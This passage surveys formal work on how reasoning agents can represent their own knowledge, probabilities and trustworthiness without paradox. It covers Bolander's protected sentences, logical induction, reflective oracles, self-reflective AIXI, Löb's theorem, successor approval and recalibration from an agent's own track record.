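If no path in the graph goes on forever, one can settle the truth of the sentences at the ends of the paths and work backwards, so no paradox arises. A cycle rules out this method, but it doesn't always lead to a contradiction. For example, "This sentence is true" lies on a cycle, and one can consistently call it either true or false. Avoiding contradiction therefore doesn't require excluding every cycle.

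Arrows from "not", "and" and "every" always lead to a sentence with a simpler structure, so they can't form a cycle by themselves. An arrow from Kφ can lead to a more complex sentence, because Kφ contains only φ's code number. Bolander proves that every cycle includes both an arrow from some Kφ and a generalization about what someone knows. Regular sentences contain no such generalizations, so they are safe.

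Bolander then looks for generalizations that are also safe, mainly by guarding them, as in "For every *regular* sentence x, if Sue knows x, then Bill knows x." This sentence applies "knows" to a variable, so it isn't regular itself. Its instance about itself is therefore true whatever Sue and Bill know, and the arrow that would have completed the cycle doesn't affect its truth. Bolander calls sentences with this kind of guard protected, and counts all regular sentences as protected too. He proves that all seven principles are consistent if they apply only to protected sentences.

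The table compares what an agent can reason about under each approach. The operator column applies to a simple language without the substitutions that Perlis describes.

| Sentence | Operator | Regular sentences | Protected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not know that the striped block is on the white block" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Bill knows everything Sue knows" | No | No | If limited to regular sentences |
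| "Some of my beliefs are false" | No | No | If limited to regular beliefs |
| "I have no contradictory beliefs" | No | No | If limited to regular beliefs |
| "I do not know this sentence" | No | No | No |

Protected sentences also cover most uses of common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, everyone sees that the emperor is naked, but this becomes common knowledge only when the child says so aloud. With a predicate, an agent can express the whole list in one sentence, and that sentence is protected as long as the original fact is regular. Without this limit, the agent could form "This sentence is not common knowledge", which leads to another paradox.

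Bolander proves that the principles are consistent by constructing a case in which the agent knows every true protected sentence and no false one. Such an agent is never ignorant of where a block is, so the proof doesn't show that an agent like the blocks robot can safely add a claim of ignorance to the principles. The sentence "The striped block is the striped block" shows how such a claim can still go wrong, even with a guard. A designer would have to check each kind of ignorance claim separately.

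A designer also cannot expect a complete list of safe sentences. Bolander cites a 1992 result by Vann McGee, which implies that no mechanical procedure can generate a largest possible set of safe instances of the principles. Researchers can find larger sets than the protected sentences, but they have to prove that each set is safe.

### Giving up a principle or changing the logic

A designer could instead apply fewer principles to every sentence. Arithmetic and closure alone let the robot draw useful conclusions from its beliefs about the blocks, and it can also keep consistency and positive introspection. These four principles can all hold at once because they are all true if "believes" means "can prove in ordinary arithmetic", provided arithmetic is consistent. The robot then does not believe β, which makes β true. It avoids contradiction because it never comes to believe that it does not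 believe β.

This reasoner lacks negative introspection and self-trust. Losing negative introspection matters little, since no program can confirm every case in which a sentence fails to follow from its beliefs. Self-trust is harder to give up, because a reasoner constantly relies on its earlier conclusions. However, Löb's theorem limits self-trust even for reasoners without negative introspection.

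Changing the logic lets the reasoner keep both the language and the principles. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply everything, so the reasoner could believe β and its negation while still reasoning normally about trucks. In classical logic, a contradiction spreads in two steps. From β, one can infer "β or the truck fits through the tunnel". From this and "not β", one can infer that the truck fits. Many paraconsistent logics block the second step. But a robot uses the same step when it knows that the striped block is on the white block or on the floor, sees that it isn't on the white block, and concludes that it is on the floor. Under such a logic, the robot would need another way to justify this inference.

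Other proposals add further truth values besides true and false, or replace yes-or-no belief with probabilities.

A reasoner could also wait for a contradiction to appear and then repair it. Anderson and Perlis's metacognitive loop does this, for example, when a friend misses an appointment. Bolander points out that the right repair depends on the cause. If the contradiction came from a false belief about the friend, the reasoner can withdraw that belief. If it came from the paradoxical sentence β, withdrawing a conclusion won't help for long, because the reasoner can derive it again from the same principles. The reasoner would have to recognize the paradox and stop applying those principles to β.

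### Whether layers are enough

In the interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), about a decade after his thesis, Bolander said that he had changed his mind about the remedy and now preferred operators. He had become interested in how knowledge changes when an agent acts, and the logic that suited this work treats knowledge as an operator. He added that operators often need less computation, and that most researchers in logic and AI had also chosen them, partly to avoid the paradoxes.

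When knowledge is represented with operators, it comes in layers. The bottom layer is about the world, the next is about knowledge of the world, and so on. No statement can be about its own layer. Bolander thinks this may be enough in practice, since people manage complicated social lives with only a few layers.

An agent with a fixed number of layers cannot solve some problems. In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see mud on the others' foreheads but not on their own. A parent announces that at least one child is muddy and repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if they are muddy. The muddy children can eventually work it out from the others' silence, but each additional muddy child requires another layer of reasoning about what the others know. An agent limited to four layers would fail if there were enough muddy children, though this weakness seems tolerable for a household robot.

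The more serious loss is that the simple operator logic Bolander had moved to can't express generalizations such as "Some of my beliefs are false", which he said he still found interesting and important. He pointed to richer operator logics that include "every" and "some", and to a robot bartender whose designers used a heavily restricted version of one to keep its reasoning fast. He was unsure whether agents with strong introspective abilities would eventually need self-referential sentences as well.

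His earlier work suggests that an agent can have many of these generalizations without giving up layers. A protected sentence generalizes only about knowledge of regular sentences, so in effect it is about the layers below its own. "Some of my beliefs about blocks are false" fits this pattern, and a robot could use it as a reason to check its beliefs about blocks. But the robot cannot include that sentence among the beliefs it doubts.

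## Can a reasoner describe its own probabilities without contradiction?

Consider the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below one half." A reasoner that has degrees of belief, instead of simply believing or not believing, can form it by the same arithmetic that produced β. Call it λ (lambda), and write P(λ) for the probability that the reasoner gives it. Then

λ ↔ P(λ) < 0.5

Suppose the reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly and with certainty. If P(λ) is 0.3, for instance, it gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(λ) is 0.3". Suppose also that its probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and give equal values to sentences that are provably equivalent. There are two cases:

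- If P(λ) is below 0.5, the reasoner is certain that it is. It is therefore certain of λ, which makes P(λ) equal to 1.
- If P(λ) is 0.5 or more, the reasoner is certain of that too. It is therefore certain that λ is false, which makes P(λ) equal to 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no value of P(λ) is consistent. Replacing yes-or-no belief with probabilities doesn't remove the paradox unless the reasoner's self-knowledge also becomes weaker.

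### Knowing a probability to any precision, but not exactly

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to weaken it very slightly, in a paper called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Their principle covers every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The interval between a and b is open, so it excludes its endpoints. If P(φ) is 0.3, the reasoner is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but the principle never makes the reasoner certain that P(φ) is exactly 0.3.

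If P(λ) were 0.4, the reasoner would be certain that it was below 0.5, and the old contradiction would return. A value of 0.6 also leads to a contradiction. But if P(λ) is 0.5, every open interval around it includes values both below and above 0.5. The reasoner can then give probability 0.5 to the claim that P(λ) is below 0.5, as λ requires. An outsider can see that λ is false, since 0.5 is not below 0.5. The reasoner can't reach this conclusion by combining all the intervals, because first-order logic cannot rule out a number that differs from 0.5 by less than any positive fraction.

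One can also treat this as a search for a fixed point. One picks a trial value for P(λ), supposes the reasoner knows this value, and works out what P(λ) would then have to be.

| Trial value | Result with exact self-knowledge | Result with open intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With exact self-knowledge, no trial value leads back to itself. With open intervals, 0.5 does.

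A version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist for all the reasoner's sentences at once. The theorem applies to rules that allow a range of results for each input, as the last column does at 0.5. Roughly, each range must have no gaps, and a result allowed for every input in a series must also be allowed at their limit. Exact self-knowledge fails the second condition because the trial values 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on all give 1, but their limit, 0.5, gives only 0.

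MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which prevents a language from defining its own truth exactly. The loophole is narrow but useful, since few decisions depend on the difference between 0.5 and a number infinitely close to it. A more serious limitation is that the proof shows suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them. Coherence also requires the reasoner to give probability 1 to every theorem, however hard it is to prove.

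### Beliefs as prices

A reasoner with limited time can be unsure about things that logic settles. For example, arithmetic determines whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, so a coherent reasoner must give that claim a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would do better to give it about 10%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a computable method for handling this kind of uncertainty. The method also gives the reasoner increasingly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities.

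"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 is a price of 70 cents. The reasoner sets new prices each day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on current and past prices.

A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover takes ten days to prove the sentence, the trader has risked only $5. Every share it buys after that costs 50 cents and is already worth $1, so its profits grow without limit.

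A logical inductor is a computable process that sets prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if it chooses its trades in time polynomial in the number of days.

The traders in effect check the reasoner's beliefs for errors, without needing to understand what the beliefs are about. If the prices of φ and "not φ" add to 80 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of receiving $1. It can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of φ and ψ is true, though neither can be proved separately. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

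### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

The right prices depend on how the traders will respond, and the traders' responses depend on the prices. This circularity causes trouble with a sentence χ (chi) that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader can profit at any price by buying one share if the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and the share the trader buys will pay $1. Otherwise, χ is false and the share it sells is worthless.

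Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the size of each trade to vary continuously with the prices. A permitted trader might buy 100 × (0.5 − p) shares at price p. It would buy one share at 49 cents, buy half a share at 49.5 cents, and sell one share at 51 cents. At exactly 50 cents it doesn't trade, so it makes no profit. Any continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

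To find prices for many sentences at once, they use a rule that adjusts each price by the number of shares the trader wants:

new price = old price + shares bought

Sales count as negative purchases, and the result can't go below 0 or above 1. If the trades are continuous, so is the rule, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it for the full $1, or sells it for $0, and none of these can make a profit. For the trader that switches abruptly between buying and selling χ, the rule turns every price below 0.5 into 1 and every other price into 0. This jump leaves the rule without a fixed point, just as it did for exact self-knowledge.

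Continuity limits how precisely a trader can read the prices. The trader can still react sharply, for instance by going from no shares to a full share as the price falls from 50 cents to 49.9, but its trade can't jump between prices that are arbitrarily close together.

The full algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders. On day n it takes the first n of them, limits their possible losses, gives less weight to those further down the list, and combines their trades into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, and so on, so the combined trader's total gain never exceeds $1 and it cannot exploit the prices. If any efficient trader could exploit them, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

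The list includes every efficient trader, however it reasons, so the traders don't all share the reasoner's faults, as copies of it would. But they all depend on the same theorem prover to establish what is true. If one of the prover's axioms is false, a trader that rejects that axiom can't profit from being right.

### Biases that show in the prices

Suppose that sentences whose price has jumped by more than 20 cents since the day before cost 80 cents on average, but only 60% of them are true. A trader could sell one share of each, collecting 80 cents and paying out 60 on average. If the pattern continued, the trader would exploit the market, so a logical inductor must eventually stop overreacting in this way.

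Garrabrant and colleagues' unbiasedness theorem makes this precise. It concerns an endless series of sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which an efficient program can list and the theorem prover will eventually settle. A weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 determines how much the i-th sentence counts. The weights can depend on the prices, provided that they vary continuously with them and an efficient program can work out the rule. They must also add up to infinity, so that the pattern never dies out. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The bias after n sentences is

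bias = Σ wᵢ × (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where Σ means the sum over the first n sentences and Pᵢ(φᵢ) is the price of φᵢ on day i. If three sentences with full weight each cost 80 cents and two of them are true, the bias is (−0.2 − 0.2 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.13. The theorem guarantees that the bias returns arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, and that if it settles down at all, it settles at 0.

This is a much stronger property than being well calibrated. Suppose 70% of a logical inductor's answers were right overall, but an efficient program could pick out a group that was right 95% of the time. The inductor couldn't keep assigning every answer a probability of 70%, because the weights could single out that group.

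The bias may never settle, though, even if the inductor reasons well. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each whole group is true or false depending on a digit of π that is too hard to calculate in time. A reasoner should give each sentence a probability of about 50%, but its probabilities will look far too low after a long run of true sentences and far too high after a longer run of false ones. A second theorem shows that the bias converges to 0 if an efficient program can find out whether the earlier sentences were true before the inductor has to price the next one.

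### What a logical inductor believes about its own probabilities

The inductor's language includes enough arithmetic to describe the program that sets its prices, so the inductor can form sentences about its own probabilities. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that this approach doesn't use a belief operator. Their reasoner can therefore express the kind of self-reference that led to contradictions for yes-or-no belief.

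The introspection theorem concerns a series of sentences, one for each day, and an interval for each sentence's probability. The designer also chooses a safety margin that shrinks towards 0 over time. The theorem guarantees that

- if the probability lies inside the interval by more than the margin, the inductor is almost certain that it lies inside
- if the probability lies outside the interval by more than the margin, the inductor is almost certain that it doesn't lie inside.

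"Almost certain" means that the remaining doubt also shrinks towards 0.

Suppose the interval runs from 0.7 to 1 and the margin has shrunk to 0.01. If the inductor has learned the pattern and its probability for today's sentence is 0.73, it will be almost certain that this probability is above 0.7. If the probability is 0.705, the theorem guarantees nothing. A monitor that reads a system's confidence with a small error has the same difficulty near a threshold. For the inductor, the band of doubtful cases keeps narrowing but never disappears.

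Traders enforce this accuracy because they can read the prices. If a share in today's sentence costs 73 cents, while a share in "Today's sentence is priced above 70 cents" costs only 60 cents, a trader can buy the second share. The theorem prover will eventually check the calculation, and the share will pay $1. An inductor that kept making this mistake would be exploitable. But a single mistake loses it very little money, so the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy for any particular sentence on any particular day.

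The theorem covers the inductor's beliefs and their strength, but not the reasons for them. A price combines the influence of many traders, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the way it changes is "not very transparent". An inductor could describe a rise in its probability from 0.4 to 0.7 very accurately without having an explanation that an engineer could use.

### The liar sentence with a price

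Each day has its own version of the paradoxical sentence, which is true exactly when the reasoner assigns it a probability below a fixed threshold that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these probabilities converge to the threshold, so if the threshold is 80%, they eventually stay very close to 80%.

The price settles there because traders could easily tell whether the sentence was true if the price were clearly higher or lower. At 70 cents the sentence would be true, so traders would buy it and push the price up, and at 90 cents it would be false, so they would sell.

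When the price is very close to 80 cents, traders can't tell which side of the threshold it will fall on. If it seemed 90% likely to fall just below, a share would be worth 90 cents on average and cost about 80, so traders would buy more. If it seemed only 70% likely to fall just below, they would sell. The price therefore has to fall just below the threshold about 80% of the time, as far as any efficient trader can tell. By the unbiasedness theorem, the proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%, although it may not settle there.

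Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, your probability rises above 80% and makes the claim false. If you become confident that you won't, your probability falls below 80% and makes it true. You end up so close to 80% that you can't predict whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it.

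This also applies to the earlier paradox, "I do not believe this sentence". Suppose an inductor believes a sentence when it assigns that sentence a probability of at least 0.95. The paradoxical sentence is then true exactly when its probability is below 0.95, so its probability settles near 0.95. The inductor may believe one day's version of the sentence and not the next day's, without being able to tell which it believes. It avoids contradiction without restricting its language, because it is unsure about itself where certainty would be inconsistent.

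### Accurate eventually

All these guarantees concern the long run. A trader exploits the market only if its potential profits are unlimited, so the definition allows any finite series of bad prices. Someone could replace a logical inductor's first million days of prices with nonsense, including its prices on statements about itself, and it would still be a logical inductor.

It is also impossible to calculate in general how long a theorem's price will take to approach $1. Suppose a formula could give, for every theorem, a day after which its price would stay above any chosen level short of $1. One could then find out whether an arbitrary sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If a proof existed, the search would eventually find it, and if not, the price would not approach $1, so it would eventually be below some level after the day the formula gave for that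 level. Since no program can always determine whether a sentence is provable, no such formula exists for any logical inductor.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To set a single day's prices, it may have to try possible lists of prices one by one until it finds one that works. It can't choose which sentences to work on, so it doesn't do metareasoning in Russell and Wefald's sense. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal, like Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's theory, but it resembles the practical method of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that continuity is a general way for limited reasoners to avoid these paradoxes. That seems plausible, because a real monitor has limited precision, but they haven't shown that a practical system would get similar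 guarantees.

### An oracle that answers at random

A related construction, the reflective oracle, lets programs predict one another or themselves. It is an imaginary device that programs can consult while they run, and it answers questions about those same programs. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

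Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were greater than 0.5, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction; if it were less, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. But if the probability is exactly 0.5, the oracle can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which matches the assumed probability.

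How often the oracle answers yes must depend on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the oracle must answer yes only 20% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 the other 80%. A fixed-point theorem again guarantees that suitable answers exist for all programs together. No ordinary computer can give all these answers, so reflective oracles are useful mainly for studying idealised agents.

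### An agent that predicts its own actions

Marcus Hutter designed AIXI as a model of perfect decision-making with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that might describe its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI treats itself as outside this environment. It can't simply add its own actions to the things it predicts, because it is not computable, so it is not among the programs it considers.

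Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, removes this obstacle by letting the programs consult a reflective oracle. The possibilities the agent considers then include its own behaviour, which it can learn to predict. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI predicts its actions and observations together. It plans only one step ahead, choosing the action that leads to the most reward given what it predicts it will do later.

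This helps when the agent doesn't fully control what it does. For example, a robot cleaning up a nuclear site might enter rooms where radiation corrupts its memory and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, because it would always plan to behave properly next time. The self-reflective version can learn from its record that it misbehaves there, and stay out of them.

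However, an agent that predicts its own actions can also doubt itself without good reason. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a nearby island. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, staying put is worth 5, and drowning is worth −100. If the agent thinks it is 95% likely to swim, jumping is worth

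0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

so it stays where it is. It therefore never finds out that it would have swum. The oracle has made its self-predictions consistent, but consistency doesn't give it evidence about situations it avoids. An agent that planned the whole sequence in advance would jump, but it would also lose the ability to learn that radiation makes it misbehave.

An agent that predicts its own choices faces another difficulty. If it read its own source code, it might become certain of what it would do. It could not then evaluate the alternatives, because it would be conditioning on events with probability 0. Wyeth's agent never assigns a probability of exactly 0 to any finite series of actions and observations, so the calculation is always defined. Wyeth leaves open what happens when some of these probabilities become extremely small.

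Wyeth also tried to prove that the agent would act almost optimally in a deterministic environment if it initially gave enough probability to the combination of the true environment and its own way of acting. A later note reports that the proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth thinks a different kind of oracle might repair the result, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

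## How far can a reasoner trust its own reasoning?

A logical inductor comes to know its own probabilities almost exactly. But a reasoner can know that it gives a sentence a probability of 0.95 without knowing whether to trust that probability. A theorem that Gödel published in 1931 implies that no consistent reasoner capable of arithmetic can prove that its own methods lead only to true conclusions. A reasoner can instead check how often its past conclusions were right, but philosophers still disagree about what it should do if its record is poor.

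### Löb's theorem

Take a reasoner that accepts only what it can prove from a fixed set of axioms, including those of arithmetic. Write □φ for "I can prove φ". The reasoner trusts its own proofs of φ if it can prove

□φ → φ

or "If I can prove φ, then φ is true." One might expect a sensible reasoner to accept this for every sentence, but Gödel's theorem rules that out. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed exactly how limited this trust has to be. His theorem is that if the reasoner can prove □φ → φ, it can prove φ.

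Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof in twelve lines. It uses a sentence ψ (psi) that amounts to "If I can prove this sentence, then φ", which the diagonal lemma supplies:

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

Suppose the reasoner can prove □φ → φ. It can then reason as follows:

1. By the construction of ψ, if ψ is true, then □ψ → φ is true.
2. So if I had a proof of ψ, I could turn it into a proof of □ψ → φ. If I could also prove □ψ, I could prove φ. In symbols, □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
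3. If I had a proof of ψ, I could check it and so prove that ψ is provable: □ψ → □□ψ.
4. From steps 2 and 3, □ψ → □φ.
5. I can prove □φ → φ, so with step 4, □ψ → φ.
6. Step 5 is equivalent to ψ, so I have now proved ψ.
7. Since I have proved ψ, I can prove □ψ.
8. From steps 5 and 7, φ.

The proof never assumes that φ is true, so φ can be a false sentence such as "The 3-metre truck fits through the 2-metre tunnel." If the reasoner could prove that any proof of this sentence would be correct, it could prove that the truck fits. If it could prove the same about every sentence, it could prove everything, including contradictions. A consistent reasoner can therefore prove □φ → φ only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

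Now let φ be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, □φ → φ means that the reasoner can't prove 0 = 1, or in other words that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a consistent reasoner can't prove this. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931. This limit doesn't make the reasoner unreliable. Someone with stronger axioms may be able to prove that all its conclusions are true, but they can't prove the same about their own conclusions.

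### Believing that one is consistent

The same proof works for belief if the reasoner can form ψ, believes what follows from its beliefs, has positive introspection, and believes every theorem of its own logic. Ahrenbach points out that KD45, the standard logic of an ideal believer, meets all these conditions except the first. If its language can express ψ, KD45 becomes inconsistent. One of its axioms is that the reasoner never believes a contradiction. The reasoner believes this axiom, so it also believes that if it believed a contradiction, the contradiction would be true. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction, which violates the axiom.

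A reasoner can be consistent, have positive introspection and think about self-referential sentences, as long as it doesn't believe that it is consistent. Ahrenbach prefers to let it keep that belief and give up positive introspection, which removes step 3. Instead, he requires that a reasoner believe φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ.

This blocks Löb's proof for belief, but the repair seems incomplete for knowledge, which Ahrenbach's logic also covers. In his logic, whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem, including this principle. By Montague's theorem, these assumptions and the sentence "I do not know this sentence" lead to a contradiction, even without positive introspection. The logic avoids the contradiction only if its language can't express that sentence, but Ahrenbach criticized the standard logics for having to exclude sentences of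 this kind.

Löb's theorem can also be useful. For example, it shows that two copies of a program will both cooperate if the program cooperates whenever it can prove that the other copy will. If the statement φ, "Both copies cooperate," had a proof, each copy would find it and cooperate, so φ would be true. The copies can work through this argument themselves, so they can prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem they can then prove φ, and both cooperate. Ahrenbach cites work by Barasz and colleagues on such programs, and Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

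### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined what Löb's theorem means for self-modifying systems in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, and it considers building a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. Building the successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that everything the successor does will be safe.

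The agent knows that the successor will act only after proving that its action is safe. It therefore needs to prove, for every action a, that

□(a is safe) → a is safe

The successor uses the same axioms as the agent, so both can prove the same statements. If the agent could prove, for every action, that a proof of the action's safety implies the action is safe, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. A consistent agent that knows of no other reason to trust the successor can't approve it. The same problem arises if the agent considers leaving itself switched on, since tomorrow's version is also a successor with the same axioms.

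The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose system 3 can prove that system 2's conclusions are true, system 2 can prove the same of system 1, and system 1 can't prove it of any system strong enough to be useful. An agent that uses system 3 can approve a successor that uses system 2, which can approve one that uses system 1, but that last agent can't approve a useful successor. Each successor can prove less than the agent that approved it, even if it has a faster processor.

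The original agent could avoid the problem by checking each of the successor's proofs before the successor acts, but then the successor could act no faster than the agent could check. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in general terms, because an agent that could predict the successor's every action in detail would already be as smart as the successor. So the agent needs some version of the general assurance that Löb's theorem rules out.

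The mathematician Nik Weaver responded in 2013 by changing what the agent has to establish. He added a notion of assertibility to arithmetic, and his systems can prove that whatever they prove is assertible. An agent whose rule is to act when it is assertible that an action is safe can approve a successor that follows the same rule. But the agent can't generally infer that an assertible sentence is true, so the designer has to decide whether a successor whose actions are assertibly safe is good enough.

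### From proof to expectation

A logical inductor, whose probabilities are market prices that no efficient trader can exploit, can trust its axioms without proving them consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the axioms are consistent, the inductor comes to expect no contradiction within any computable limit on proof length. The limit can grow with time, for instance from 2¹⁰ symbols on day 10 to 2¹⁰⁰ on day 100. As the days pass, the inductor becomes almost certain that no proof within the current day's limit leads to a contradiction, long before anyone could check all those proofs.

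A program that assumed every set of axioms was consistent until it found a contradiction would do equally well here. But given a list of inconsistent theories that an efficient program can generate, the inductor learns to distrust each one in time, even if the theory's shortest contradiction is extremely long. It never becomes certain that its own axioms have no contradiction of any length, because that can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms.

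Trusting one's axioms is different from trusting one's own judgement, which for an inductor includes guesses as well as proofs. The inductor's probability for a sentence today is close to the probability it expects to have later. If it expected the price of a share in the sentence to rise from 60 cents to 80, a trader could profit by buying today and selling later.

A reasoner can expect its future probability for a claim to equal its current one, on average, and still not trust its future self, as an example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is sure that by next month it will have worked out whether φ is true. It also expects that it will then give φ a probability of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected future probability is 0.5, the same as today's, but it has no trust in its future self.

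The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, it guarantees that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

The vertical bar means "given that". If the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above 0.95, it would immediately give φ a probability of at least about 0.95, even if φ had seemed unlikely before.

The exact theorem replaces the condition P_later(φ) > p with a weight w between 0 and 1. The weight is 0 if the later probability is p or less, rises steadily just above p, and then stays at 1. Let t be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let E_now be the inductor's current expectation. In the long run,

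E_now(t × w) ≥ p × E_now(w)

with an error that shrinks towards 0. Suppose the inductor sees a 20% chance that its later probability for φ will be well above 0.95, and otherwise expects it to be well below. It must then give a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 to φ being true *and* its later probability being that high. The perverse reasoner has a 50% chance of being confident later, so it would need about 0.475. It actually gives this combination 0, because it expects to be confident only if φ is false.

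The weight has to rise gradually because of self-referential sentences. Let φ be "Next month, my probability for this sentence will be below 0.95." If the inductor learned that the probability would be above 0.95, it should conclude that φ is false, so the rough version of the theorem fails. If it learned only that the probability would be extremely close to 0.95, it would give φ a probability of about 0.95. The inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general while recognizing that it could do better than them on a paradox.

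### What the self-trust theorem leaves out

The self-trust theorem concerns beliefs about sentences, so it doesn't solve the problem of approving a successor's actions. An agent may expect its successor to judge correctly whether a bridge will hold, but it still needs to know what the successor will do with that judgement. Two systems with the same accurate beliefs can act very differently if their goals differ.

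To trust a choice, an agent also needs sensible beliefs about what would happen if it chose differently, even when it can prove that it won't. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such impossible cases. Wyeth's swimmer stays ashore because it might choose to sink, which shows how much can depend on an agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take.

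For choices where these difficulties don't arise, trusting beliefs and trusting decisions are more closely related than they seem. In *Deference Done Better*, Kevin Dorst and colleagues (2021) study a condition very like the rough self-trust formula, but applied to every quantity and not only to the truth of single sentences. They prove that someone's probabilities satisfy this condition towards an expert exactly when that person, for every decision, would rather use the expert's probabilities than their own. Their result takes the payoffs of each option as given, but an agent reasoning about its own actions may be unable to supply them.

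The theorem also applies only to later stages of the same program, running correctly. It doesn't cover a successor with a different design, or a robot with memory corrupted by radiation. Like the other guarantees for logical inductors, it holds only in the long run, so it can't guarantee any particular judgement.

An inductor can still learn from another reasoner's record to trust it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy and his collaborator Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. After verifying enough of these claims, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones that he could not yet prove. A reasoner can check its own record in the same way, and may find it poor.

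### A confident answer with a poor record

Higher-order evidence is evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning rather than about the subject of that reasoning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Roush (2017) describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. Her lack of sleep isn't evidence about the patient, but it is a reason to doubt the diagnosis. In another case, an eyewitness identifies someone they saw close up, then learns that witnesses are generally overconfident, especially when under stress.

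Suppose a system analyses some data and gives its answer a probability of 0.95. According to its records, it gave the same probability to 1,000 earlier answers of this kind, but only 600 were right. It hasn't found a mistake in the new analysis. Should it keep its probability at 0.95, lower it to 0.6, or choose something in between?

David Christensen has argued in several papers that higher-order evidence should change one's confidence in the original conclusion. Roush turns a similar idea into a rule for recalibration:

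P(φ | my probability for φ is x, and such judgements are right at rate y) = y

Here x is 0.95 and y is 0.6, so the system should move to 0.6. It would do so if the answer came from another program with the same record, and there doesn't seem to be a reason to treat its own answer more favourably.

Roush (2009), in *Second guessing*, defends the rule with the Principal Principle, which holds that someone who knows the objective chance of an event, and nothing else relevant, should be that confident it will happen. For example, a person who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time should give heads a probability of 0.6. Roush holds that a reasoner's known rate of being right should guide its confidence in much the same way.

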